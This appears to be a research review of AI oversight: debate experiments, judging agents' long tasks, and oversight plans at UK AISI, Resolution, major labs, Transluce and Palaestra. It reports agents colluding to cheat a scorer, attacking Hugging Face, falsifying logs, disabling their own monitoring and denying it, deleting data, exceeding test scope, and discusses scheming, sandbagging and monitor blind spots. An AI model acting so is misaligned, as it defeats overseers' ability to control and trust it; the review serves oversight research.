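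The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing gives 0.5. The task is hard for current models. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of April 2026* reports that the best model in the original benchmark study scored 0.77, and people with help from a model scored slightly lower.

Yudelson and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate over a lone judge. They had more success with a group of agents working in parallel, each looking for one narrowly defined kind of sabotage, such as test data leaking into the training data. The group scored about 0.09 higher than the lone judge, though the difference was within noise.

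An AUROC based on so few codebases is very imprecise. If there were nine sound and nine sabotaged codebases, all independent, the standard error of a score of 0.77 would be about 0.11. Comparing the methods on the same codebases helps, but a gain of 0.09 could still easily be luck. The experiment is also too small to rule out a gain of 0.05 from debate.

The investigators' advantage, if it is real, could also come at least partly from extra computation, since a group of agents does more work than one judge. A lone judge might improve just by averaging its scores over several attempts. To show that narrow assignments help, researchers would need to compare the investigators with a lone judge given the same amount of computation.

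The idea for the parallel investigators came partly from *How good are slop-vestigators?*, which tests whether models can reproduce an investigation into a swarm of OpenAI agents that had colluded through a message board on a wiki. The best models recovered up to 51 percent of the findings, and did better with more time. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the swarm came from an internal deployment, even when the researchers altered the evidence to point to Anthropic. Several investigators built on the same model might therefore all miss the same thing.

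### Comparison with code and logic questions

The clearest recurring finding is that a judge's performance depends on the evidence it sees. On reading comprehension questions, Khan and colleagues' model judge was most accurate when it saw quotations without arguments. The small reviewer in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* missed every omission when it saw only a patch, but did better with test results. Seeing alternatives side by side also seems to help in both question answering and agentic tasks. Most of debate's advantage in Arnesen and colleagues' study came from reading both sides' speeches, and models on TRACE found more manipulation when they could compare runs. But on long trajectories, comparing two runs can lower a judge's accuracy.

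The experiments also repeatedly suggest that a judge needs a minimum level of ability. Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped on code and logic when the weak judge was above a capability threshold. Engels and colleagues built a similar threshold into their model of the four games. FormalJudge's results suggest that the threshold depends on how researchers divide up the work, since a 7-billion-parameter model did well when it had to answer only small questions. This is less certain because the labels came from a panel of models.

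Only one study has so far found a clear benefit from debate. Elasky and colleagues found clear gains in three of five pairings, while Yudelson and colleagues found little or no gain. Sample size may explain much of the difference, since Elasky and colleagues had far more items than the few codebases in Auditing Sabotage Bench.

The other study also reported AUROC, while Elasky and colleagues reported macro-F1. Their judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. A judge could do that just by becoming stricter, without getting better at ranking good work above bad, and this could raise macro-F1 but would leave AUROC unchanged. Some of the gain on programming problems did depend on how strict the judges' instructions were. If Elasky and colleagues had reported AUROC, the difference between the studies might have been smaller.

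The task itself may explain the rest. Debate helps when the critic knows something the judge doesn't, and the judge checks the critic's claims. Debaters could search a story for the relevant passage, and a capable critic can test a short program thoroughly. In a sabotaged codebase, the honest debater first has to find the sabotage, and the best models often fail to. If both debaters miss it, they have nothing useful to tell the judge. Parallel investigators spend their effort on the search, which would explain any advantage they had.

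Researchers could test this explanation on sabotaged codebases by comparing a judge working alone, a judge aided by a critic who has to find the fault, and a judge aided by a critic who is told where it is. If the judge improves only in the third case, debate works on this material but the critics can't find the faults. If the judge does not improve even then, the problem lies in the debate or the judge, and critics who are better at finding faults would not be enough.

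## How frontier systems are used, and what their supervisors must judge

The case for moving to agentic tasks depends on what people now use frontier models for. Developers increasingly deploy them as agents, and the tasks that agents can finish have grown much longer in the past year. Question answering experiments therefore resemble the supervision of these models less closely than they would if the models mostly answered questions.

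### A week's work

METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, usually the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

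METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A reviewer who checked such a task by redoing it would also need about a week.

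Models do less well when the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they did poorly when METR asked them to design new evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because software can check the results. A shortage of reliable judges may therefore be one reason models lag on other work.

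The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. People still approve some actions and read much of the finished work.

### Three jobs of oversight

Supervisors of AI systems do three different jobs.

| Job | What the supervisor judges | What a wrong verdict can do |
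|---|---|---|
| Scoring in training | A finished answer or practice run | Teach the model to repeat a fault |
| Approval | A proposed action | Let harm happen, or block useful work |
| Review | A completed run and its product | Leave damage unrepaired and its cause unknown |

Developers also audit models before release, as Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues note in *Loss of Oversight*. However, these audits look for concerning behaviour in the model generally and do not assess a particular piece of work.

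Question answering experiments are most useful for studying how supervisors score a model's work during training. The supervisor judges finished work, and a delay does no harm if the practice runs stay inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from real systems. Elasky and colleagues had this kind of scoring in mind when they measured how often judges accepted wrong solutions.

The evidence a judge may use can depend on whether it is reviewing an agent's runs or scoring them in training. OpenAI aims not to grade a model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning, because it expects that enough such pressure would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. It disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, though it found no clear harm. A judge that reads an agent's reasoning might therefore do well in an experiment and be suitable for reviewing runs, but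 not for scoring them in training.

Approval is harder to study with existing question answering experiments. Researchers can turn a proposed action into a yes-or-no question, but half of the answers in their experiments are usually wrong, while most actions in real use are harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge stops 90 percent of harmful actions and 5 percent of harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5 percent, well above that of the best judge on the harder part of *AgentHorizon*. Over 10,000 actions, it would stop 9 of the 10 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the actions it stopped would be harmful.

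*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approving each action in a long task "impossible by construction". A supervisor could approve the plan instead, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who sees only a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a later command. The latter paper recommends measuring how often supervisors detect a problem, how well they intervene, and whether the system recovers.

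Reviewing an agent's record resembles the reading comprehension experiments in that a few lines of a very long text may be decisive. But a reviewer may not know what to ask and may need more than a verdict. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including what "motives" led the agents to misbehave and how training produced those motives.

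Some systems combine review with the power to stop an agent. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it, and stopping the agent does not undo the action. The monitor can only send an alert in some configurations, and it does not cover one of OpenAI's interfaces. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

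### Faults that no single answer reveals

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that agents complete by obtaining hidden codes. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' conduct in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

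Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, summarised their findings from about 1,300 transcripts. One agent set up the board after deciding that it could not solve its task legitimately. Within hours, the agents had found a general way to work out the codes without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject codes obtained by obvious cheating, so they tried to make their work look legitimate. Some ended their own runs to help others learn how the scorer worked. The most common reason for joining the attack on Hugging Face was also to learn about the scorer.

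A judge who saw only the submitted code could not have told that the agent had cheated. Even a full transcript might not have been enough, because a run that an agent sacrificed for the group could look like an ordinary failure unless the judge also saw the message board or other agents' runs. In most oversight experiments, including those on agents, the judge gives a verdict on one item at a time.

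The agents also tampered with the evidence. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained command outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, though the investigators found only tests that were easy to notice. They saw no agent succeed in editing the original source of the transcripts, and agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, a debate about these runs could not treat every line of the record as verified, whereas Khan and colleagues could treat quotations from a story that way. The investigation covered a single week and did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

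Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October were much smaller. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that turned off automatic alerts to the security team while making a repair. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. Another agent was migrating a program and removed its connection to the monitoring system to match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed the connection.

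Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring. OpenAI suggested that the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The incidents happened during internal coding tasks and were not among OpenAI's most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

A test comparing the migrated program with the reference version might have rewarded the agent for removing the monitoring. To judge the repair, a supervisor would have needed to know the earlier instruction and how far it was meant to apply. The migration agent's denial, by contrast, was a false answer to a factual question. A judge with access to the code could have settled that question, perhaps with help from debate, but only once someone had thought to ask it.

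These cases show that such faults occur in real work, but not how often, because companies and investigators report only the failures they notice. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many properties that let supervisors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

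### What people can review

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that adding a human supervisor does not solve the problem. Reviewing only the output misses errors, and developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, so people have to supervise agents in real time. But agents produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Users who receive repeated permission requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

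Experienced developers take shortcuts too. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The agent that deleted an online shop's order records while repairing the shop's date parser would have passed both checks if its plan had mentioned only the parser.

Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that when a machine does most of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is happening, which leaves them badly prepared for the rare emergency the machine cannot handle. A programmer who only approves an agent's code may similarly become worse at judging it.

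They also describe how failures in one job of oversight can spread to another. Suppose a tired user approves plans because they sound confident and are easy to skim, and the developer uses those approvals as training data. The model then learns to write plans that discourage careful review, even if nobody intended it to.

This is a position paper, and its claims are not equally well supported. Research on automation has documented complacency and loss of skill for decades. The evidence about AI agents is newer and relies partly on users' own accounts. The paper does not measure how much a supervisor's accuracy falls after weeks of overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of an agent carrying out a long plan.

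Most debate experiments cannot settle this disagreement, because they test judges who are paying attention to a task designed to be difficult. Carro and colleagues' human participants, for example, judged only one item each. A more realistic experiment would have people judge many runs over several weeks, nearly all of them sound, and compare their accuracy at the start and end. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors in agents' output to check whether supervisors still notice them. In an experiment, those errors would also provide the ground truth.

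### Much supervision is still grading

Agents' work is often more like question answering than the incidents suggest. People usually judge the finished product, such as a commissioned report or a software patch, rather than the steps that produced it. This may be even more common with longer tasks, since few people will watch a week's work step by step. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For work like this, a supervisor who can reliably recognise a bad product is already valuable.

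Developers can also restrict what agents can do, which leaves fewer harmful actions for a supervisor to catch. The AI Security Institute took this approach after its own agents went beyond their task during a cybersecurity test and acted against real people. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests and tightened controls on internet access. It also introduced real-time monitoring, so it did not rely on restrictions alone.

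Research may be the most important work that supervisors have to grade. Many plans for making very capable AI safe have AI agents do a growing share of the safety research. Supervisors would then have to decide whether the research was good enough to rely on.

### When good-looking research is wrong

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which agents help people study the next, more capable generation of agents. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new agents are not scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of their own). If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them.

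Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

1. Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system.
2. These judgments are fuzzy tasks, and people make systematic mistakes on them. Agents trained on human approval will learn to produce work that contains the mistakes people miss.
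3. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, the error might come to light only after developers had deployed a dangerous system.
4. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to train them to do so.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot than errors in human research, partly because some will be unlike any that people make. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming. A reviewer who would never choose such a name might not think to check for it. Agents can also produce more work than people have time to read.

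Even if every paper is sound within its stated uncertainty, someone has to combine the results. Suppose each of ten papers has a 20 percent chance of wrongly suggesting that a system is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and they would all be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 10 percent. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and their reviewers may share them too.

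Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies, one of which is scalable oversight. The other is to train agents on tasks that are easier to judge and hope that what they learn carries over, but researchers can't confirm that it has without judging the harder tasks. Debate can break a difficult judgment into smaller ones, but experts will still disagree on some of them. Debate also normally treats the parts as steps in a deductive argument, and has no satisfactory way to combine probabilities whose errors are related. This concession deserves some weight because three of the paper's four authors, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, have worked on debate.

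The argument shows how the plan could fail, but not how likely that is. Bowkis and colleagues cite current models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or claim to have finished work they have not done, but acknowledge that many such errors are fairly easy to catch. They predict that future errors will be harder to catch, which is plausible because training on approval removes the errors that people notice first. But checking could also improve quickly, as it has for errors in economics papers.

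### Is judging research more like question answering?

Judging research is similar in form to question answering. The judge receives a finished document and decides whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The judge usually has time to think, and a wrong verdict does no harm until someone acts on it. The task is hard mainly because the judge is less capable than the system that did the research, and question answering experiments can reproduce that gap with hard problems and weaker judges.

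An agent's research paper may not contain the evidence needed to judge it. The agent may have picked its statistics after seeing the results, or dropped the experiments that disagreed with its conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an apparently straightforward task, such as automatically searching a model for bad behaviour, involves many choices about what to look for and how to interpret each run. A judge may need the agent's trajectory to tell whether those choices were reasonable. The debate experiment on sabotaged research code did not include trajectories.

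A safety assessment is even harder to judge, because its faults may lie in how papers relate to each other. For example, ten results may all depend on one assumption, and neither a standard exam question nor a single trajectory would test whether a judge can recognise this. Replacing questions with agents' runs would therefore still leave out an important part of the problem of judging safety assessments.

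Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing tasks with known answers from expert-graded work, of the kind used in sandwiching, and from research completed after the model's training data ends, so that the model cannot have learned the result. They also propose asking one team to hide errors across a collection of papers while another tries to find them with help from agents. Researchers could run these experiments with and without giving judges the agents' full records. If judges caught just as many errors from the papers alone, they could supervise that kind of research by grading the product. If the records helped, experiments that left them out would underestimate what a well-informed judge could do.

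## What laboratories and institutes plan

Several organisations have published plans for oversight research, most of which treat long, hard-to-check work by AI agents as the case that will matter in the end. The plans differ on what to study first. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began with honest answers to questions. Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation, begins with theory, and Palaestra Research begins with problems that a program can check.

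### Honesty first

UK AISI's alignment team set out its priorities in May 2025. It chose to begin with honesty because many of the ways a misaligned system could do great harm depend on deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would be harmful. The team also considered honesty easier to define than other goals, and sometimes possible to check. It hoped honest systems could then help with the rest of alignment research, though it noted that an honest AI researcher could still be wrong.

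In the same month, Buhl and colleagues worked out what this would require in their sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. A sketch leaves gaps where the evidence does not exist yet.

Buhl and colleagues considered an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own research. One copy of the system, the oracle, discusses research ideas with developers but cannot run code. Another copy works as an agent inside an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, and it uses the data centre however it likes for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends back something like a research paper. Buhl and colleagues expected each run to replace one or two weeks of human work. Their detailed argument covers only the agent, but they expected most of it to apply to the oracle too.

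The argument rests on four claims.

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases. (Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers.)
3. That fraction stays small once the company puts the agent to work.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

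The last two claims connect honest answers to safe conduct. The company holds a debate on each of the agent's actions and keeps training the agent on the results while it works, which should stop it from becoming less honest. The agent will still make some mistakes, and Buhl and colleagues assume each one does as much damage as possible. But they argue that sabotaging research would take several bad actions, such as faking data or putting false claims in the paper, and that the agent is unlikely to take enough of them in one run.

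Suppose a run has 1,000 actions and sabotage takes at least five bad ones. If the agent errs at random on 1 action in 1,000, the chance of five or more errors in a run is about 0.4 percent. At 1 in 100, it is about 97 percent. The argument therefore depends on a very low error rate, and even then it can fail if errors cluster. UK AISI warned that the worst case is a system that can choose where to fail. Over 100 runs, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 allows 100 bad actions, and a scheming agent could take five of them in the same run without raising the average. Resetting the data centre after each run makes it harder for runs to coordinate, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

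The company uses the agent's final paper only if it passes every one of several more debates. If each debate independently had a 30 percent chance of missing a fault, five debates would all miss it only 0.24 percent of the time. But if the judge has a blind spot, the same fault may get through all five.

Buhl and colleagues did not think the argument was strong with existing techniques. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids a winning strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. They also had little experimental evidence, since most debate experiments had used QuALITY and simple debates that did not break arguments down very far. They were unsure whether debaters could defend research judgments step by step, because some truths may be knowable only from experience with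 many similar cases. Experiments with questions that can be settled by quoting a story provide little evidence about that.

The sketch applies only where a few mistakes can do little damage. For higher stakes, Buhl and colleagues suggested checking candidate actions before the agent takes any of them. This would suit irreversible steps, but they expected it to solve only part of the problem.

### What UK AISI asked others to test

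In its May 2025 agenda, UK AISI described three kinds of experiment. The first, sandwiching, can show whether an oversight method encourages accurate work on tasks that people can already judge. The team warned, however, that alignment methods may work unusually well on tasks that are easy to oversee, so these tasks may hide the methods' failures. The second kind tests an assumption on which a theoretical argument depends. In the third, a red team trains bad goals into a model, and researchers apply the alignment method without knowing what the red team did, then measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. The agenda does not specify whether these experiments should use question answering or agentic tasks.

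The Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025, asked for work on both question answering and agentic tasks. Its backers include UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

Some of UK AISI's requests need only questions with known answers. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* asks researchers to use existing models and datasets, such as GPQA, to test protocols like prover-estimator debate, which are newer than those in earlier experiments and less close to the original debate game. It also asks for experiments that work with small models, since researchers have struggled to show benefits beyond two turns of interaction even with the strongest models. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks for a set of questions on which a dishonest debater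 could win with an obfuscated argument.

UK AISI wants benchmarks in which the judge does not see all of the agent's actions. It cites Michael and colleagues' hidden-story experiment as an example of oversight under partial observation. On this view, the reading comprehension experiments are a starting point for work on agents. UK AISI also wants a benchmark for judging research advice, with scores that do not rise simply because developers use more computing power and train models on more checkable tasks. Otherwise, an improvement might show only that models had become more capable in general.

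For some long tasks, feedback arrives too late to help much. For example, nobody can fully check advice on designing an experiment until someone has run it. UK AISI suggests training models to give answers that are consistent with one another, but notes that some such methods could cause misalignment.

When a request has many correct solutions, a misaligned coding agent could always choose a correct repair that leaves an opening for a later attack, and a judge who checked only whether the repair worked would approve it every time. UK AISI asks for training methods that make an agent's choice among correct solutions suitably random, and for red-team tests of those methods. An experiment with one right answer and one wrong answer cannot reveal this problem, because the agent has only one correct answer to choose.

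Much of UK AISI's funding call concerns scalable oversight and debate, but UK AISI explained that this reflects what its teams and collaborators had worked on, not how important it considers each topic. The funded projects cover a wider range. According to the grant announcement, one brings in the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to study how rules, incentives and information could help control AI systems. Applications are closed, and UK AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

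By May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the institute were proposing to give an agent the notes, meeting records and code from a finished research project, then compare how well it and people could continue the work. They also suggested testing how well training on an easier task carries over to harder research. Older models would be useful for this because more of the completed research would be new to them.

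Another of their ideas is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and the first agent's score would depend on the accuracy of those predictions. People would have less to read, and scoring would not require an expert. But the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so it would not expose an error that ran through all of the research.

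### Theory first at Resolution

Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who worked on UK AISI's safety case sketch, so agreement between the two organisations is not independent support for either plan. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on its hiring progress and computing needs. It plans small and medium-sized experiments but no large training runs.

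Resolution's founders want reasons to expect that a system that behaves well under controlled conditions will also behave well elsewhere, such as on large, long tasks in the real world. Agentic work is therefore part of what they want to make safe, but they do not discuss in their launch post whether oversight experiments should use questions or agents' runs.

One of its aims is to prove what it calls asymptotic guarantees, meaning that with enough training time and data, a training protocol such as debate makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. The founders plan to prove this under simplifying assumptions, then look for ways to bring real training closer to those assumptions. They do not expect to prove it for neural networks. They also want to know which outcomes training can reach, because even if honesty is the best strategy in debate, debate is useless if practical training never finds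 that strategy.

Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example of how this could work. Researchers would write a simplified mathematical model of a system with superhuman rules of thumb, then ask whether an oversight protocol still works in it. If they found an obstacle, they would look for one algorithm that fails because of it and another that overcomes it. They would show the difference with a proof or a small experiment, and developers could then try the better algorithm on their own systems. This approach also responds to Irving's complaint that past experiments were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

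Resolution expects theory to benefit especially from automation, because AI systems do well on work they can check, such as proofs. Its founders concede that their proofs will concern toy systems and that further experiments could always add confidence. The main uncertainty is whether the assumptions hold for real work. Prover-estimator debate, for example, needs arguments whose conclusions do not change with small errors. Researchers would have to study real research and real agents' runs to find out how often arguments meet this condition.

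Irving also wants Resolution to publish the obstacles it finds as readily as its successes. Evidence that an oversight method fails could justify slowing development. The founders chose to stay independent of AI companies partly so they could draw attention to such evidence.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI

Google DeepMind (2025) set out its approach in an April post, which describes "amplified oversight" as the ability to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad. But one of the post's examples of misalignment involves an action. An AI system asked to book cinema tickets hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. A judge who saw only the confirmed booking would not detect the hack.

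The Decoder reported that the company was exploring debate, with models giving feedback on each other's answers. It used a move from a Go match to show how hard it is to judge a strong system. A human player would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the move, and a judge at the time might have marked it as a mistake, but people later regarded it as a turning point.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team now focuses more on getting its work into production. They still recommended the company's 2025 paper on technical safety as the best account of its overall vision. Their highlights include work on norms for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company's researchers had also run Kenton and colleagues' nine-task comparison, which used questions in every task.

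Anthropic's 2023 debate agenda was explicitly about question answering. Bowman described a human judge choosing between two possible answers. The aim, according to Bowman's slides, was to correctly answer factual questions that "no human could otherwise answer". This continued the approach of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants answered multiple-choice questions with an unreliable assistant. The 2023 agenda is too old to show what Anthropic plans now.

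Arb Research's December 2025 review of AI safety work listed no public alignment agenda for OpenAI and instead mentioned the personal views of Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher. According to The Decoder, Google DeepMind described OpenAI's strategy as focused on automating alignment research, and argued that automation should be a supporting tool. If that description is right, OpenAI's supervisors will have to judge research that looks good but is wrong. Both accounts come from outside OpenAI. OpenAI's own guide to misalignment monitoring covers agents, but it is a manual for developers, not a research plan.

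Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that all three companies rely on some mixture of character training, scalable oversight and monitoring. Character training is meant to give a model generally good dispositions, so that it can help supervise later models. Irving said the companies improve their oversight methods by trial and error, and he worries that they could settle on methods that work now but fail with superhuman systems. Irving is an informed outsider, but he founded Resolution because he considered the companies' approach insufficient.

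### Questions about another model's behaviour

Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI agents, plans to keep the question-answering format but make the questions about AI models themselves. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposed training one model, in three stages, to answer questions about another. Examples include whether the other model deliberately underperforms in tests, and whether it is trying to solve a task or just exploiting the scoring.

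1. The oversight model learns from the results of a large number of varied experiments on the other model.
2. It practises harder oversight tasks whose answers a program can verify.
3. It learns to answer questions in ordinary language and to turn them into tests.

The tests are Python programs. In Steinhardt's example, a program generates 20 tasks of a given kind and gives each to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. A third model scores the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10. If the average is more than 1.5 points higher without the label, the program reports that the model underperforms when told it is being tested. The oversight model learns to predict the results of such programs and to find the kinds of task that produce a given result.

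Steinhardt argues that the training data can never be "wrong" because researchers can get the correct result by running the program. This solves part of the answer-key problem, but a program's output can be correct without measuring what the person wanted to know. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the model never underperforms on purpose, the gap would still exceed 1.5 by chance about 0.9 percent of the time. An oversight model that searched 1,000 kinds of task would then find about nine false examples.

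Steinhardt wants people to run the programs and examine the results for themselves. Repeating the test with new tasks would remove nearly all of those nine examples. New tasks would not help if the scoring model rated the unlabelled replies higher for an unrelated reason, such as their style.

Steinhardt hypothesizes more broadly that any well-defined oversight question can take this form, but many questions about agents are not well defined at first. For example, to ask in this form whether an agent should have deleted an online shop's order records, someone would have to write a program that specifies what the shop's owner would accept. FormalJudge had the same difficulty translating requests into formulas.

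The plan is to build the oversight model in stages, like the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and to check at each stage whether the approach is on track. Steinhardt expects many of the details to change.

### A staged route from code to fuzzy tasks

Palaestra Research, where Elasky and Nakasako work, has the plan that most directly addresses the choice between question answering and agentic tasks. Elasky and colleagues began with code and logic so they could check the judge's labels.

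- **Mathematics graded by a rubric.** The grader checks specific points in a solution instead of only the final answer. Each point gives the critic a small claim to dispute.
- **Coding agents' trajectories.** The critic looks for undocumented edits, attempts to cheat, cover-ups, and inconsistencies that no single step reveals.
- **Long, fuzzy tasks.** The critic might find a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal, another explanation for an experiment's result, or contradictions between sections of a long document.
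- **Training through debate.** Researchers would see whether critics learn to make objections that are easier to check, and whether rebuttals become useful.

These steps change different features of the original experiment, which should make failures easier to explain. If debate worked on rubric-graded mathematics but failed on trajectories, the cause would more likely be the length of the runs than the lack of a single final answer to check.

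The plan sets no standard that results must meet before the researchers move to the next step. The audit they recommend could provide one, but it needs some items with known answers. By the third step, those answers would probably have to come from expert graders or planted faults.

Elasky and colleagues also point out that working with trajectories changes the task from labelling answers for training to monitoring. Serious faults are likely to be much rarer in monitoring than wrong answers were in their experiments, so they would need to measure false alarms on data with a realistic rate of faults.

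Coefficient Giving has funded both Palaestra's experiments on checkable tasks and Resolution, whose work begins with theory.

The table compares the plans and the evidence behind them.

| Body | Tasks | Reason | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Questions, agents' runs that the judge sees only in part, and research | Honesty is easier to define than other goals and could support safe conduct | A safety case sketch with major gaps |
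| Resolution | Mathematical models and small experiments; no stated choice between questions and agents' runs | Tests on current systems may miss problems that appear in superhuman ones | Earlier proofs about debate, under strong assumptions |
| Google DeepMind | "Answers", though one of its examples is an agent's action | Developers need to tell good behaviour from bad to train systems well | Debate beat assigned consultancy on questions, but often did not beat a judge working alone when nothing was hidden |
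| Anthropic (2023 agenda) | Factual questions with two possible answers | People need true answers that they could not find themselves | People with an unreliable assistant did better than either alone |
| OpenAI (monitoring guide) | Agents' runs | Developers need to catch misbehaviour during use | A working monitor that can miss problems and raise false alarms |
| Transluce | Questions about another model's behaviour | Programs can provide verified results for training | Worked examples of questions turned into programs |
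| Palaestra Research | Code and logic, then rubric-graded mathematics, agents' trajectories and fuzzy tasks | Researchers need reliable labels to learn how debate helps | Clear gains in three of five pairings on code and logic |
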